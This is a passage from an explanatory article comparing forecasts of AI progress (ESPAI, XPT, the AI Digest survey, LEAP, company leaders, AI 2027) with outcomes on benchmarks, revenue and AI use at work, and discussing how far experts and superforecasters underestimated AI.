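The typical member of each group did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did no better than extending the trend.

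### A more optimistic group

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 what would happen by the end of the year. It recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and they were not typical of the field. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the answers, reports that half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less.

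The forecasters' median predictions for five benchmarks were fairly accurate. They forecast 40% on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where 1 is the level of a human expert, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software (a forecast of 88% against a result of 80.9%). They were too low on OSWorld, a test of using a computer (60% against 72.6%), and on Cybench, which uses problems from cybersecurity competitions (62% against 82%). Some had expected companies to keep strong Cybench results quiet, so part of that error came from misjudging what companies would publish rather than what models could do.

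The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a year), but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Even with the correct starting figure, the two- to threefold growth that many of them assumed would have produced a forecast of at most $19.2 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

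The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers posed by its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The outcomes depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as on what its models could do.

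### LEAP's first results

LEAP's members were less optimistic and, on benchmarks, less accurate. Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was higher than most of the panel's, but the best score passed it within months.

In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about four years earlier than the median forecast. But the set had only 15 problems, so 14% means about two of them and 33% means five. According to a note beneath the post, earlier models had between them already solved three. Todd gives a figure of 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps for a different set of problems, which would make the forecasting error harder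 to dismiss.

METR's time horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. In METR's new measurement, 18 days after the survey opened, the time horizon had already risen by 1.6 hours, compared with the 1.9 hours that the median expert expected it to gain by December. In October, Todd thought it was on track to reach about six hours by the end of the year.

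The errors were smaller for AI use at work. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. LEAP's median expert forecast 18% of work hours for 2030. Reaching that would require growth of roughly 26% a year, which is quite possible.

The table gives a selection of forecasts and outcomes. Where the forecast is a year, it is the median date for an even chance.

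| Forecasters | Event or measure | Forecast | Outcome | Reality compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | Not by 2023 | Slower |
| ESPAI 2016 | Fold laundry as well as people | About 2021 | Not by 2023 | Slower |
| ESPAI 2016 | Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | As forecast |
| ESPAI 2016 | Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 | Faster |
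| ESPAI 2022 | Write a good high-school history essay | 2025 | 2023 | Faster |
| ESPAI 2024 | Solve a long-open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 | Much faster |
| XPT, 2022 | Mathematics olympiad gold, July 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Achieved | Faster |
| XPT, 2022 | Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram, 2024 | Experts $3.50, superforecasters $4.50 | $7.50 | Slower |
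| AI Digest | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | As forecast |
| AI Digest | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Slower |
| AI Digest | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Faster |
| AI Digest | Annualised revenue of three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Faster |
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Much faster |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Faster |
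| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 | Ahead of schedule |
| Most forecasters, per Todd | Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Faster |
| Superforecasters, per Todd | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Faster |

### Do experts underestimate AI?

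Todd concludes from results like these that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. The table seems to support this, but its rows aren't independent. In the XPT, experts gave each of the four AI outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were unrelated, multiplying these ratios would give 65-to-1 evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. If one unexpected improvement in language models caused all four, the evidence is closer to that from a single question, about 3 to 1. Five of the ESPAI 2022 milestones that arrived early came from a single product, and Epoch AI notes that scores on the AI Digest's benchmarks tend to rise together. The record may contain only a few separate surprises, such as the language models of 2022 and 2023 and the faster progress since 2024.

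The choice of questions also matters. Organisers like benchmarks because they resolve quickly and with little dispute, and AI companies work hard to improve their scores on them. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. They deserve only modest credit for this, since "not much will change" is usually a safe forecast for a large economy. But a list of mainly economic questions would have given a much less dramatic picture.

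The revenue forecasts are the best evidence that forecasters underestimated more than benchmark results, because revenue reflects what customers actually paid for. Still, $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP, so revenue can grow several times faster than expected without noticeably changing GDP.

Several rows also count forecasts that were exceeded before their deadline. LEAP's experts expected 20% of ride-hailing trips to be in autonomous vehicles by 2030, AIgazine reports. If the share turns out to be 5%, that error can't be counted until 2030. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its questions had deadlines at the end of 2025. Its respondents overestimated progress on some questions and underestimated it on others. But they expected unusually fast progress, so they would look well calibrated in a year when progress was fast.

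The 28-year error in the ESPAI forecast for mathematics is hard to explain by the choice of question or the date of scoring. From 2022 to 2026, most researchers and superforecasters seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks with checkable answers. The record doesn't support the same conclusion about physical work or the economy as a whole.

### Company leaders and other optimists

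Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were closest to the truth and only slightly too optimistic. He thinks someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence those leaders warned of.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering picture. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions, and only the one about an olympiad gold medal had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code. Five predictions are too few to rank forecasters, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are more likely to be extreme. It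 also grades each prediction only as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never does. Todd's more forgiving standard allows for delays, but it is easier to choose an allowance that fits once the outcome is known.

Such verdicts can change quickly, as they did for *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress published in 2025. In October 2026 Todd cited an estimate that events had moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario. But Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, when the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up AI research enough to put events five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland helped to write *AI 2027*, so he was partly judging his own work. The calculation also rests on METR's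 rough estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said that the speed-up had surprised even them.

### The superforecasters' side

Superforecasters can reasonably argue that their record on AI doesn't discredit them. In the XPT, they made four bad AI forecasts but still matched the experts across 38 questions. Their usual caution about rapid change also helped them forecast climate technology more accurately than the experts did.

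Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also points to their record outside AI. Across the 16 Senate races it scored, superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won Alaska, where counting was unfinished. This evidence has the same weakness as the AI scorecards, because a strong election for the Democrats improved several of the superforecasters' scores at once. They were more confident than the market in the Democrats who won Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and Iowa alone accounts for about two-fifths of the gap.

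Good Judgment has also disputed how others report superforecasters' views. In early 2026 LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment replied in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many of them expected an early win for AI partly because of how the benchmark works. ForecastBench includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps, and it tests so many AI systems that one could win by luck.

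These are fair criticisms of the benchmark, but AI forecasters have kept improving on it and elsewhere. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who had doubted a year earlier that AI was close to matching skilled humans, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the two were statistically level on ForecastBench by July 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led the best AI team by only 0.26 points per question in a separate contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. AI forecasters have not yet beaten skilled humans, so the 2028 forecast remains open, but the superforecasters' date looks better than the experts'.

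The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected. Superforecasters may therefore have learned from their earlier misses, and raising all their estimates because of the XPT results could mean correcting an error they have already fixed.

AI may also be harder for anyone to forecast than most subjects. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The platform's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, but on AI questions the improvement was only about 70% as large. However, Metaculus may just have asked harder questions about AI.

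### From next year's benchmark to 2050

Accurate forecasters in the XPT disagreed about the long run, which makes a good short-range record less useful. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

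One reason is that people can predict similar benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expected AGI by about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree largely about how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, so next year's scores could match both men's forecasts without bringing their AGI dates closer together.

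Correcting the long-range dates for past errors doesn't work well either. The 2024 forecast for mathematics was about 29 years, but AI took less than two, while the 2016 forecasts for laundry and Angry Birds were too short, so no single factor could correct both. HLMI's date also depends on the slowest tasks, and solving a famous mathematics problem early doesn't show that a machine will soon be able to wire a house. In 2023 ESPAI's respondents thought wiring a house would take AI 17 years, ten fewer than the mathematics problem. The early proof would bring HLMI closer if AI researchers can also speed up work on robots, but the resolved forecasts contain almost no evidence about that.

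The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, that would be strong evidence for the experts' view, because they thought it nine times as likely as the superforecasters did. The result would barely distinguish between the groups if he hasn't, since the experts gave that outcome a 91% chance and the superforecasters 99%.
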